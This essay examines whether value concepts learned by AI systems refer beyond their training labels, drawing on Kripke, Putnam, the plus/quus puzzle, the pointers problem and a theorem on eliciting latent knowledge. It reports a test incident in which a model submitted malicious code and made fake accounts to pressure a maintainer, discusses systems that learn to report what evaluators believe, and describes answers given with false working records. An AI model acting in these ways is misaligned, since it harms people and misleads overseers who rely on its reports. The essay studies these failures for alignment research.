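# Do learned value concepts refer to something beyond their training examples?

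## What would it mean for a learned value concept to refer to something?

A value concept is whatever inside an AI system sorts situations as good or bad, fair or unfair, harmful or harmless, and can guide what the system does. Engineers usually have the system learn such concepts from evidence (human judgements, labelled examples, large bodies of text) rather than writing them down as rules. This approach is called value learning. A concept learned this way might be about something in the world, or only about the features that the training examples happened to share. This is a question about reference, the relation between a word or concept and the thing it is about, its referent. Philosophers have argued over reference since Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, mostly about personal names and words like "water". Their theories fall into two broad families. According to descriptivism, a concept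 refers to whatever fits a description that its user associates with it. According to externalism, reference depends partly on facts outside the user's head.

Research on AI seldom asks what a learned value concept would refer to. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Most of the papers do not define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. Preferences have the advantage that researchers can record them. But a record that somebody preferred one answer to another does not identify what the better answer had more of, which is what a value concept would have to refer to.

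### A case unlike any in training

Suppose a company trains a system to screen its chatbot's advice. Staff collect ten thousand pieces of advice and label each one "harmful" or "harmless". The harmful examples include doubling a dose of heart medicine, mixing two cleaning products in a closed bathroom, and putting one's savings into a stranger's scheme. After training, the system classifies new advice of this kind almost without error.

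The system is then given a different kind of case. For eight months the chatbot has given a lonely man kind and accurate advice, but each week it has also suggested that he needn't trouble his sister or his friends with what is on his mind, since he can talk it over with the chatbot. By the end he speaks to hardly anyone else. No single message would injure anybody or cost anybody money, and the system outputs "harmless".

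Most people will want to call that output wrong, but it is not obvious what would make it wrong, since nobody labelled this case. The staff might disagree about it, or they might have called the advice harmless in the first month and changed their minds after meeting the man. If the output is still a mistake, something determined the right answer before anyone gave it.

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) uses the standard word "extension" for the set of things a term is true of. The extension of "rabbit" is the set of all rabbits, including the ones nobody has seen. He warns that this is a severe idealisation, because most words have borderline cases, and it is often unclear which cases are borderline. "Harmful" is surely as vague as "tree", but that is no great obstacle, since a vague term can still have clear cases on either side of its boundary.

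Let *E* be the extension of "harmful", meaning the set of all advice the word applies to, and let *f*(*x*) = 1 when the system outputs "harmful" for a piece of advice *x*, and 0 when it outputs "harmless". The output is correct when *f*(*x*) = 1 and *x* is in *E*, or when *f*(*x*) = 0 and *x* is not in *E*. *E* cannot be the set of cases where *f*(*x*) = 1, because then the system could never make a mistake. It also cannot be the set of advice that the staff labelled "harmful", because then no new advice could be harmful. The company's 99% accuracy figure comes from comparing *f* with the judgement of its staff on ten thousand cases and some others like them. To extend that figure to the lonely man, the company would have to know whether his case is in *E*.

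His case is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an AI was trained on and those it later meets. In training, each piece of advice stood alone and did its damage at once, but here the damage comes from many pieces of advice adding up. One result of such shifts is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system stays competent but pursues an aim that merely coincided with the intended one in training. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) attributes it to distribution shift and links it to spurious correlations, in which a feature accompanies the target in one environment but not in the next.

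Spizzirri (2025) argues in *The Specification Trap* that a concept can fork, and that this is a worse problem than distribution shift, which is statistical and which engineers can in principle detect and address by retraining on new data. In his example, an assistant is trained to obtain consent, which at the time means the user's explicit approval. Later the assistant builds up such rapport that users approve of things they would otherwise have refused. Consent as explicit approval has now separated from consent as unmanipulated choice, and the original training examples do not distinguish between them. The lonely man's case looks similar, but whether it is a fork depends on what "harmful" referred to when the staff did their labelling. If *E* already included slow isolation, the concept has not forked, and his case is just an instance of it that the staff had not come across.

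### What a word means and what makes it mean that

Two easily confused kinds of theory bear on this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* distinguishes a semantic theory, which assigns contents to the expressions of a language, from a metasemantic theory, which states the facts that give the expressions those contents. The entry compares this to an anthropologist studying table manners, who could describe which actions count as rude in a given community or explain how a community comes to have one set of manners rather than another. In David Kaplan's example, quoted in García-Carpintero's *Foundational Semantics I*, it is a semantic fact that "ohsnay" means snow in Pig Latin, while the reason it does is some kind of historical or sociological fact.

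"Harmful advice is advice that leaves a person worse off" is a semantic claim about what a concept means. Two engineers could accept this definition and still disagree about what would make the concept inside their system have that meaning. One might point to the inferences the network draws, the other to the labels and the people who wrote them. A company that drafts a better definition of harm has improved its semantics but has not yet shown that anything in the network has that meaning. Descriptivism and externalism are both answers to the metasemantic question of what gives a concept its meaning.

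### Descriptivism, and Gödel and Schmidt

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes descriptivism about names as the view that a speaker who uses the name "N" refers to an object just when the speaker thinks of N as the one and only F, and the object is in fact the one and only F. More flexible versions replace the single description with a cluster. The name then refers to whatever has most of the properties in the cluster, perhaps with some counting for more than others, and refers to nothing if no object qualifies. Some descriptivists hold that the description gives the meaning of the name, while others make the more modest claim that it only determines which object the name refers to.

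The view also applies to general concepts, and it is attractively simple when the concept belongs to a machine. Suppose training has left the screening system with the equivalent of the description "advice that leads to bodily injury or loss of money". Its concept then refers to whatever fits that description. The lonely man suffers neither, so the output "harmless" is correct by the system's own concept, and the problem is that the word has a different meaning for the staff. If the description is instead something like "whatever makes people's lives go worse", the same output is a mistake.

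The best-known argument against descriptivism comes from Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man named Schmidt actually proved it, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and was credited with the theorem. Schmidt would then be the only person who fits the description that ordinary speakers attach to "Gödel", so descriptivism implies that they are talking about Schmidt when they use the name. Kripke argues that they are talking about Gödel and believe something false about him.

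If Kripke's judgement about the story is right, fitting the speaker's description is neither sufficient for being the referent (Schmidt fits) nor necessary (Gödel does not). This counts against even the modest form of descriptivism, whereas Kripke's two other well-known objections, about necessity and about what names refer to in imagined circumstances, apply only to the version on which the description gives the name's meaning. Kripke also gives a real example, so the argument does not depend on a far-fetched story. He says that many people know Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms, which he had heard were first discovered by Dedekind, yet nobody supposes that "Peano" therefore refers to Dedekind.

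Kripke allows that descriptions sometimes fix reference. The police in London used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders, and Leverrier may have named Neptune, before anyone had seen it, as the planet that was disturbing the orbits of others. A speaker could even shut himself in a room, resolve to mean by "Gödel" whoever proved the theorem, and stick to it. He would then refer to Schmidt, who proved it in the story. Kripke claims only that most of us do not use names this way. For learned value concepts, much depends on whether a trained network is more like that solitary speaker or like everyone else.

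Descriptivists have also continued to defend their view. John Searle replied that a name's reference depends on everything a speaker associates with it, most of which no single phrase could express. In *Theories of Reference*, Raatikainen lists later attempts that include the name's causes, or the name itself, in the description. The obvious repair, "the man people generally credit with the theorem", is circular, because if everybody meant that by "Gödel", nobody would have credited anyone in particular.

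Kripke also points out that people can fix a referent by a property it might have lacked. The standard metre stick fixed the length we call a metre, but the stick could have been longer, and then it would not have been a metre long. Similarly, the staff might use injuries and lost savings to pick out harm, although harm does not consist in either, so a narrow set of examples can have a referent that also covers cases unlike them.

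### Twin Earth and externalism

Unlike the name "Gödel", "harmful" is a general term, which applies to indefinitely many things. The classic case for general terms is Putnam's. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound with a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ, instead of H2O. At normal temperatures nobody could tell XYZ from water by taste or look, and the people there, who speak English, call it "water". In 1750, chemistry on neither planet could have told the liquids apart. Oscar1 lives on Earth at that time and Oscar2 on Twin Earth, and they are exact duplicates in appearance, feelings and thoughts. Yet the extension of "water" is H2O when Oscar1 uses the word and XYZ when Oscar2 does.

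Putnam concludes that a speaker's psychological state does not by itself determine the extension of the speaker's words, since the two Oscars are in the same psychological state but their words differ in extension. The case does not establish which outside facts help determine the extension, so Putnam adds a sketch. When someone points at a glass and says "this is water", the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take any amount of scientific investigation, and a later finding can always overturn an earlier one. Pointing in this way also presupposes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what the community calls "water". If it turns out to hold gin, the speaker withdraws the definition.

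The ten thousand labels closely resemble this kind of pointing. On Putnam's model, the staff have in effect said that harmful advice is whatever is the same in the relevant way as most of these examples. A few wrong labels don't change what the concept refers to, just as a few glasses of gin mistaken for water don't change what "water" refers to. The relevant sameness can also cover cases that the staff never thought of and would have misjudged. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that scientists discovered that water was H2O without changing the meaning of the word. Someone could likewise discover that slow isolation harms people, in which case *E* included it from the start and there was no fork. But something has to determine which similarities are relevant. Chemistry does this for water, but it is far from clear what would do it for harm, and a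 variant of the story called Moral Twin Earth is the main argument that moral words do not behave like "water" at all.

These cases support externalism, the general view that reference depends partly on causes, history and the speaker's community. Kripke outlines how this works for names. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from speaker to speaker until it reaches someone who knows only that Feynman is a physicist of some sort, but who still refers to Feynman. The core idea, as Cappelen and Deutsch state it in *Reference Without Deference*, is that people can talk about the same thing while holding very different views about it, because they are connected by causes and history, not shared beliefs. They also retell Tyler Burge's case of a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He is mistaken, since arthritis affects the joints. If the doctors and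 dictionaries around him had used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, he would have had a different concept and perhaps a true belief, even though his body and his past were the same.

On the externalist account, the screening system's concept would get its reference through the staff. They learned the word "harmful" from a community that has long used it of neglect and isolation as well as of poison. If the system's concept inherits that history through the labels, the output "harmless" is false, whatever description the network has internally. Whether it does is an open question. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that such histories may be enough to let a language model's words refer, but they do not claim to have settled it.

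### Tracking, referring and guiding action

"Does the system understand harm?" combines the questions of whether an internal state tracks harm, whether it refers to harm, and whether it guides action. The state tracks harm if, over some range of circumstances, it is present when there is harm and absent when there is none. It refers to harm if it is about harm, so that its presence without harm counts as an error. It guides action if it affects what the system does.

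Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes similar distinctions. A representation, in his usage, is an internal entity that stands for something else, so a mere pattern of activity does not qualify. Knowing which concepts are active in a system is also not enough to know what it is thinking or trying to do. If the concepts for killing and for human beings are active, the system could be having a thought in favour of killing people or a thought against it, and either thought could be a goal or a supposition. His simplest example of a system with representations and goals is a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and aims at 70. If a lamp next to the thermostat heats it, its representation no longer tracks the temperature of the room but is still about that temperature. If the wire to the boiler is cut, the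 representation still tracks the temperature but no longer affects the heating.

**Tracking** can fail alone in the original example. Even if the system's concept refers to harm and the system blocks everything it classes as harmful, it still misses the lonely man. Putnam, similarly, admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still refers to elms, so he would be wrong, and not just speaking oddly, if he called a beech an elm. The natural remedy for this failure is more and better examples.

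For **reference** to fail alone, the example has to change. Let the labels come from the company's lawyers, who use "harmful" as office slang for advice that could get the company sued, and let the network's own associations with the word concern lawsuits too. Where the chatbot operates, the courts happen to be so good that advice exposes the company to a suit when, and only when, it harms somebody, slow isolation included. The system's internal state now goes up and down with harm, and it blocks harmful advice. But on either theory of reference it is about legal exposure. If parliament one day shields chatbots from lawsuits, the system will let dangerous advice through, and it will be making no mistake about its own subject. More labels from the same lawyers would not help. (A Twin Earthian who landed on Earth this morning would be in a similar position. Thirst would lead him to H2O every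 time, while his word "water" still referred to XYZ.)

Only **guidance** fails if the chatbot correctly answers "harmful" when someone shows it the eight months of messages and asks, but keeps sending them because nothing connects that answer to what it sends. Something like this has happened on a larger scale. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even when it stated, in answer to a direct question, that doing so would harm real people. They found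 similar results in models from other companies.

That is good evidence of a gap between what a model states about harm and what it does. The gap has two possible explanations. During the task, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only simulated. So the judgement of harm may have been present during the attack but had no effect, which would be a failure of guidance. Or it may not have arisen until the researchers asked, which would be closer to a failure of tracking. We can't tell which happened from the model's answers to questions, so we have to look at the network's internal states. *HARC* (2026) found that in two much smaller open models, the internal signal for harmfulness and the signal for refusing a request diverge in some layers of the network, which suggests that a failure of guidance is at least possible.

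## Can examples and feedback settle what a concept refers to?

We can call a piece of advice "harmful*" if a single message does the damage, so that harm which builds up over months never counts. The company's ten thousand labels fit this concept as well as they fit "harmful", but the two concepts differ on the lonely man's case. Countless other concepts also fit the labels. If only twenty new pieces of advice were still unlabeled, there would be 2²⁰ ways to label them, a little over a million, all consistent with the labels the staff have already given. Each further label would halve that number. But a chatbot can keep producing new advice indefinitely, so the staff will never narrow the possibilities to one.

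If the labels do not single out a concept, either something else does or the system's concept has no definite extension. Kripke argued that people face the same difficulty, even with words as clear as "plus".

### Plus and quus

The argument comes from Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out along with four decades of replies. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. A teacher asks for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic now suggests that this is a mistake, because all along she has used "plus" for a different function, quus:

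*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done correctly fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic says that to keep using "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5 when asked for 68 plus 57. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but disputes which function she meant by "plus".

The sceptic grants her a perfect memory and full knowledge of her own mind and behaviour, so the worry isn't about how anyone can know what lies beyond their evidence. If she still can't produce a fact that makes it true that she meant plus and not quus, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. The same reasoning applies to what she means today, so nobody would ever mean anything by a word. Kripke himself found that conclusion "insane and intolerable". The argument is best read as a challenge to find the missing fact.

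A general rule that she remembers from school doesn't answer the sceptic, because the rule also consists of words or symbols, and the sceptic can give those a strange reading too. The company would have the same problem if it added a written definition to its labels, such as "advice is harmful if it leaves a person worse off". The system might take "worse off" to mean worse off by the end of the day, and the ten thousand examples fit that reading as well.

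Any fact proposed to settle what a speaker means by a word has to meet two conditions. It must determine the right answer in every case, including those she never meets, and it must show why she *should* give that answer, not just predict that she will. How much the second condition matters for a machine depends on a distinction Reiland (2024) draws in *Rule-Following II* between what a word means and what a mind represents. People use words on purpose, so a word's meaning has to be able to guide them. Representing something as a table need not be deliberate, so what is represented doesn't have to guide anyone. The sceptic can still ask why the mind represents tables and not "tabairs" (a tabair is a table anywhere except at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair found there). A network's internal concept of harm seems closer to a mental representation than to a word someone chooses. If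 so, a theory of what it refers to need not explain how the network could justify applying it, but must still explain why the concept covers the cases it does and how the network could misapply it.

### Dispositions, inductive bias and shared practice

Perhaps the missing fact is what the woman was disposed to do. If anyone had asked her for 68 + 57 a year ago, she would have said 125. Kripke objected that human dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass can be disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody could ever take it there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would still be the same glass there, whereas somebody who could add those numbers would need a brain the size of the universe and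 would no longer be her.

Kripke's other objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. A man who regularly forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions fixed what he meant by "plus", 28 would be the right answer for the function he meant.

The objection about running out is fairly weak for a trained network, because the network accepts inputs only up to a certain length and engineers can run it on any of them. The objection about mistakes is as strong as ever. If a system's own responses determined what its concept applies to, the system could never be wrong about the lonely man.

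Jared Warren tries to allow for mistakes. On his account, what a concept refers to depends on how someone stably responds in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, where nothing such as drink, exhaustion or bad air interferes with their thinking. If the screening system responds "harmful" to harmful advice in the overwhelming majority of such situations, its concept is of harm, and the lonely man's case is one of its rare errors. But its responses also match harmful*, without exception. Reiland reports that Andrea Guardo raises a general form of this objection by asking what entitles the theory to treat one set of dispositions as fixing the content and the rest as slips, a question that dispositions alone do not settle.

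Another reply appeals to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Quus looks needlessly complicated, so a learner that prefers simple functions will reject it. Something like this must be part of how anyone learns from examples. But a bias explains which continuation the learner adopts, not whether that continuation is right. Simple features can be the wrong ones. An image classifier trained to recognise dogs may rely on the texture of fur or the grass in the background. Harmful* is arguably simpler than harm, since checking one message takes less work than checking eight months of them. David Lewis held that some properties are in themselves more natural than others, and so are better candidates for reference whatever the learner prefers. His answer matters most for moral words.

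Learning theory has a more formal version of the reply, in which a learner sees more and more cases and settles on the truth after finitely many changes of mind. For example, a learner can find out whether all the numbers in an endless list are positive by assuming that they are and switching for good at the first counterexample, so it changes its mind at most once. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, point out that this guarantee presupposes that "positive" keeps the same meaning as the list grows, which is what the sceptic disputes.

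Kripke's solution, which he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, looks beyond the individual. Other people are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "plus" when his answers agree with theirs often enough and his errors look like slips in a shared procedure, not bizarre answers like 5. On this view, 125 is correct because of a practice in which people check and correct one another. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this to language models and concludes that a machine's outputs can match the regularities of arithmetic without the machine following the rule of addition, because it does not take part in such a practice.

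That conclusion seems too hasty for the screening system, which the staff corrected during training and could correct again. Barman and colleagues make the narrower point that a speaker's use of a word is judged by an ongoing practice, while a model under test is judged against a fixed record of past verdicts. The practice also determines which answers count as correct without explaining what ability produces them. For "plus" this hardly matters, because the community agrees about every sum that anybody can do. "Harmful" is a harder case, since the staff might change their minds about the lonely man. If their agreement makes an answer correct, it isn't clear that they could all have been wrong before they changed their minds.

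The communal account also relies on a rule, "Say that Jones means addition only if he mostly agrees with you", and the sceptic can ask what makes it that rule and not a quus-like variant. Boghossian and others have raised this objection. Many philosophers have responded by treating facts about meaning as basic, with no explanation in other terms. They may be right, but an engineer can't use that view to work out what to look for in a network.

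### Adding longer numbers

Barman and colleagues also tested how language models extend a rule beyond the cases in their training. They trained six small open models on 50,000 sums each, using numbers up to a fixed length, and then tested them on sums with longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. In some runs, the models read numbers as ordinary text. In others, they were given a separate component that handles numbers column by column, extra numerical features added to the text, or markers that give each digit's column.

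| Model | Longest numbers in training | Help | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | none | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | column component | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | none | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | column component | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | none | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
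| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | numerical features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | none | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | numerical features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | column markers | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | none | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | numerical features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The sixth model, OPT-125M, behaved much like GPT-2. Without help, those two got only about a third of the sums right even at trained lengths, so their zeros on longer numbers are weak evidence. The results for SmolLM, Llama and Lucie are more striking, since they had nearly mastered the trained lengths and still failed almost completely on numbers three or four digits longer. The column markers provide an inductive bias. They contain no instructions for carrying and only make it easier to see which digits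 belong together, yet with them Qwen's accuracy on the longest numbers rose from zero to about a third.

The collapse in accuracy does not show that these models learned something like quus. To mark an answer wrong, the researchers had to assume that "+" stands for addition, and Kripke's question is what makes that so. As Kripke put it, the point is what a person *should* answer to stay consistent with what she meant, whatever she will in fact answer. Someone who forgets to carry gets many sums wrong but still means addition. Similarly, a model that fails on 35 digits might mean addition and do it badly. Perfect scores would not have answered the sceptic either, because he could redefine quus so that it differs from plus starting one digit beyond the longest test.

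Barman and colleagues rightly say that success on a finite test does not establish that a model has acquired the rule. They also say that Kripke's argument should lead us to expect such failures, but this does not follow, because the argument applies equally to people, and plenty of people can add numbers longer than any they practised on at school. The failures do bear on the dispositional reply. If a model's dispositions beyond the trained length aren't those of addition, then even if the model means addition, its dispositions cannot be what makes it do so.

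Their other tests compare getting an answer with applying a rule. In one, a model reads a word problem about Janet, who produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the general formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, and then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The researchers ran ten models on 214 such pairs. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when asked to solve the second problem directly. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a real difference that the direct scores did not show.

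With 13-digit quantities, Qwen3-32B's score on this transfer task fell to 43.5%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3% to 2.3%. Their formulas for the original problems remained about as good as before. Most of the drop looks like difficulty with long arithmetic, because Qwen3-32B did only slightly better (45.3%) when it solved the large problems directly with the same list of quantities. Both are open models well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, and the researchers had switched off Qwen's step-by-step thinking, so the scores are weak evidence of what current AI can calculate.

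In a test more relevant to reference, the prompt spelled out a procedure for addition, and the models had to record each step and then give the sum. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct record. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote a zero at every step, ended with a record that amounts to 100000, and then gave the correct answer, 96460, so something other than the written procedure produced the sum. Someone who saw only the answers would have had no reason to suspect this, and the company sees only its screening system's answers.

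### Learning what the teachers do

Even if a good learner never considers contrived concepts like quus and harmful*, it could still explain the labels by how people produced them. People chose and labelled the examples, so "advice that the staff would label harmful" fits all ten thousand cases and is the most accurate account of how the labels came about. But the staff were trying to identify harm, and a learner that adopts this account has learned about their labelling instead.

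More capability makes this worse. A system with little information about people can hardly model the staff, so it has to rely on features of the advice itself. A system with a lot of information about people can model the staff well, which improves its score where they make mistakes. Suppose the staff tend to approve dangerous advice if it is written in confident medical language, and that this happened in a hundred of the ten thousand cases. A system that has learned how the staff judge would match every label, so it would score better than a system that has learned what harm is, which would differ from the labels in those hundred cases.

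The two systems differ most when the chatbot's advice is optimised to pass the screen. The advice may then become more persuasive without becoming safer, as marketing does. In an extreme case, some pattern of flashing lights might make a person press the "harmless" button whatever advice they were judging. A system that had learned what makes people press the button would class that pattern as harmless too.

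Demski (2021), in a comment on *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, observes that an evaluation based only on outputs cannot distinguish a model that has learned the intended concept from one that has modelled the feedback process. It is difficult to discourage the second kind of model with more feedback on outputs, because training rewards good predictions of that feedback. Demski suggests also giving feedback on how a system thinks. The system would then have to treat every label as fallible evidence about harm.

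### The pointers problem

A more careful staff would make fewer mistakes, but care can only help so much, because people's values concern things they do not observe. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes these things as latent variables, quantities that a model of the world infers from what its user observes. For example, someone who wants a friend to be happy can see the friend smile but has to infer the happiness, and may be wrong, since the smile could be a grimace. Merely believing that the friend is happy would not give this person what they want.

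Wentworth considers an idealised human who has a causal model of the world with variables *X*, most of them latent, and a utility function *u*(*X*) that measures how good a state of the world is. She chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[*u*(*X*)], given what she has observed. This expectation is her estimate of *u*(*X*) and guides everything she does and says, but her values are about *u*(*X*) itself, which she may never learn. For example, she may hope that a man who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere, and never find out whether he is.

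An AI might learn a person's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one of the worlds, a genocide is under way in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world equal to a similar one without the genocide. In a few other worlds, the mass graves appear in news photographs, and she ranks those worlds low. The AI could conclude that she prefers worlds in which mass graves stay out of the news, which fits all her rankings but is the reverse of what she wants.

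Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures does not help much. She can't work out all their consequences, her model of the world may predict them wrongly, and some actions may not fit into her model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's. Watching what she does is no better, because her choices can't reveal that she cares about the happiness of people they will never affect.

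This difficulty can arise in the screening system when a month of messages that left the reader worse off looks the same to the staff as a month that did not. The staff will give both months the same label, and adding more labels will not separate them until somebody obtains other evidence about the readers, for example by asking their families. Smart and colleagues found that researchers relied on preference records, which have the same weakness because they record what people thought was better.

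Wentworth asks which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. Sometimes nothing does. For example, people have wanted ghosts to be happy, but an AI that tried to help them couldn't make this happen because ghosts don't exist. In other cases, there is good reason to think something does. The concept "tree" marks a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others, so the concept helps anyone who uses it make predictions. It is much less obvious whether the concept "harm" also marks such a pattern.

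Demski's post separates this problem from several others that are easily confused with it. One is that people are too limited to evaluate their own values properly, since nobody can take in a whole world, so a plan that only looks good may beat one that is good. The problem of **amplified values**, as Demski calls it, is to specify what better evaluation would be. The **compressed pointer** problem is how to give a system a small amount of information that directs it to human values, when nobody can write those values out in full. The staff's ten thousand labels were an attempt at this.

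**Identifiability** is the problem closest to quus. Even unlimited data about what people do may fit many different sets of values, because choices also depend on beliefs and irrationality. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that a preference for simple hypotheses doesn't remove the ambiguity. A hypothesis that reverses someone's values and changes her supposed irrationality to compensate can fit her behaviour and be just as simple. Armstrong proposes adding assumptions about people, of the kind people evidently use to understand one another.

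The ontology mismatch problem, which Demski takes to be Wentworth's main subject, arises when the AI's model has no variable for something people value. Even a system that has correctly identified people's values might still manipulate people by changing their values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression, which people treat as a single hidden condition but many psychologists regard as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI that models only the symptoms might try to convince people that depression is cured, which would be a disaster. Demski proposes that the AI's estimate should follow the patient's true state, as far as people can judge that by their own standards, rather than match people's estimates. People can believe that an excellent psychiatrist diagnoses depression better than they do, so they can want an AI's judgements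 to be accurate without wanting those judgements to match their own. This proposal makes clear what the staff would want of their system, but not yet how their labels could convey it.

### An impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train a system to report honestly what it believes about things its developers cannot observe. They prove that under certain conditions labels cannot guarantee honest reporting. Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for chance events, the system's decisions and the score that training rewards. Arrows into a decision show what the system can see when it decides.

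Their first example is a system that answers questions about the weather. Sunshine, *Y*, affects temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so arrows run from *Y* to the three measurements *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃. The system receives the measurements and a question, and arrows run from both to its answer, *D*. Its training score, *U*, is 1 if the answer matches the measurement asked about and 0 otherwise.

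No arrow runs from sunshine (*Y*) to the score (*U*) because the developers can only award points using information they have. They have the same weather reports as the system and no measurement of sunshine, so they can check the answer "nine degrees" but not the answer "sunny". Sunshine can still affect the score indirectly, through the measurements. In the case of the lonely man, *Y* is whether the advice left him worse off, and the staff see only the messages.

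Whether something is latent depends on the observer. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it remained latent to them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Better instruments would similarly allow the developers to check more of the system's answers, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that the developers could ever check everything of interest.

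An answer is *truthful*, in their terms, if it is true, and *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable under the system's own model. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report can be honest without being truthful. For a sufficiently capable system with enough information, honest answers are also truthful, because its best guesses are always right. Even for such a system, developers cannot simply reward true answers, because somebody has to judge which answers are true. The best an evaluator can do is reward answers that match the evaluator's own best guess, *E*.

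If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, the highest-scoring policy repeats those mistakes, because the system is scored on matching the evaluator's verdicts. Every system that performs optimally is therefore what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, one that reports what the evaluator would believe. The hundred labels for dangerous advice in medical language would have this effect. Random mistakes might not, since the system can't learn to predict them.

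The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes at all in training, but would make some in situations outside it. Their example is an engineer who grades computer code. The engineer is always right about the code in the training set and would miss subtle faults that somebody had planted on purpose. The proof has the same structure as the plus and quus argument:

1. Consider two goals. The first, *U*, rewards the answer most likely to be true. The second, *Ũ*, rewards the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict.
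2. In every training situation the evaluator is right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. Take a system that pursues *Ũ* perfectly in all situations. By step 2, it also gets a perfect score on *U* throughout training.
4. Suppose that, for all the developers know, their training method may produce any system with a perfect score. Then it may produce this one.
5. Outside training there is a situation in which the evaluator would be wrong. There this system gives the evaluator's wrong answer, whereas an honest one would give the true answer.

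Unlike Kripke's sceptic, Friedl and colleagues accept that questions such as whether the sun was shining or whether the code works have correct answers. Their theorem is about what training will produce. It is more worrying in practice than quus, because nobody expects a network to learn quus, but it makes sense for a capable learner to model the evaluator.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out certainty, but doesn't give the probability that a system will turn out to be a simulator. That probability could be one in a million or close to one, depending on step 4. Real training methods have inductive biases, and if a method is much more likely to arrive at honesty than at simulation, developers may get an honest system nearly every time. These biases determine how goals generalise in practice, so experiments on trained models are better evidence about the likely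 outcome than the theorem is. The column markers in the addition experiments are a small example of how much a bias can change what a model does beyond its training.

Friedl and colleagues also take reference for granted, since they assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables and that each question unambiguously names one of them. The failure they describe is one of guidance, because their simulator may have a good concept of sunshine and correctly represent that the sun is not shining, yet still answer "sunny" because the evaluator would think so. But the proof also applies to reference if one replaces the two goals with two candidate concepts, such as harm and what the staff would call harm. These concepts agree on every training case but differ elsewhere, and a method that does not favor one over the other may produce either.

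Finally, the result covers only training that depends on a system's behaviour. An honest system and a simulator can give identical answers throughout training and yet differ inside. Friedl and colleagues would like to see training that uses a network's internal states, which might let developers reward the honest system and not the simulator. Suppose developers found a signal inside the screening system that was active for every piece of advice the staff had called harmful. They would still need to know whether it was a signal for harm or for the staff's opinion, and the training cases couldn't tell them, because the two always occur together there. They would need an account of what makes an internal state about one rather than the other.

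## What do value concepts pick out if a description fixes their reference?

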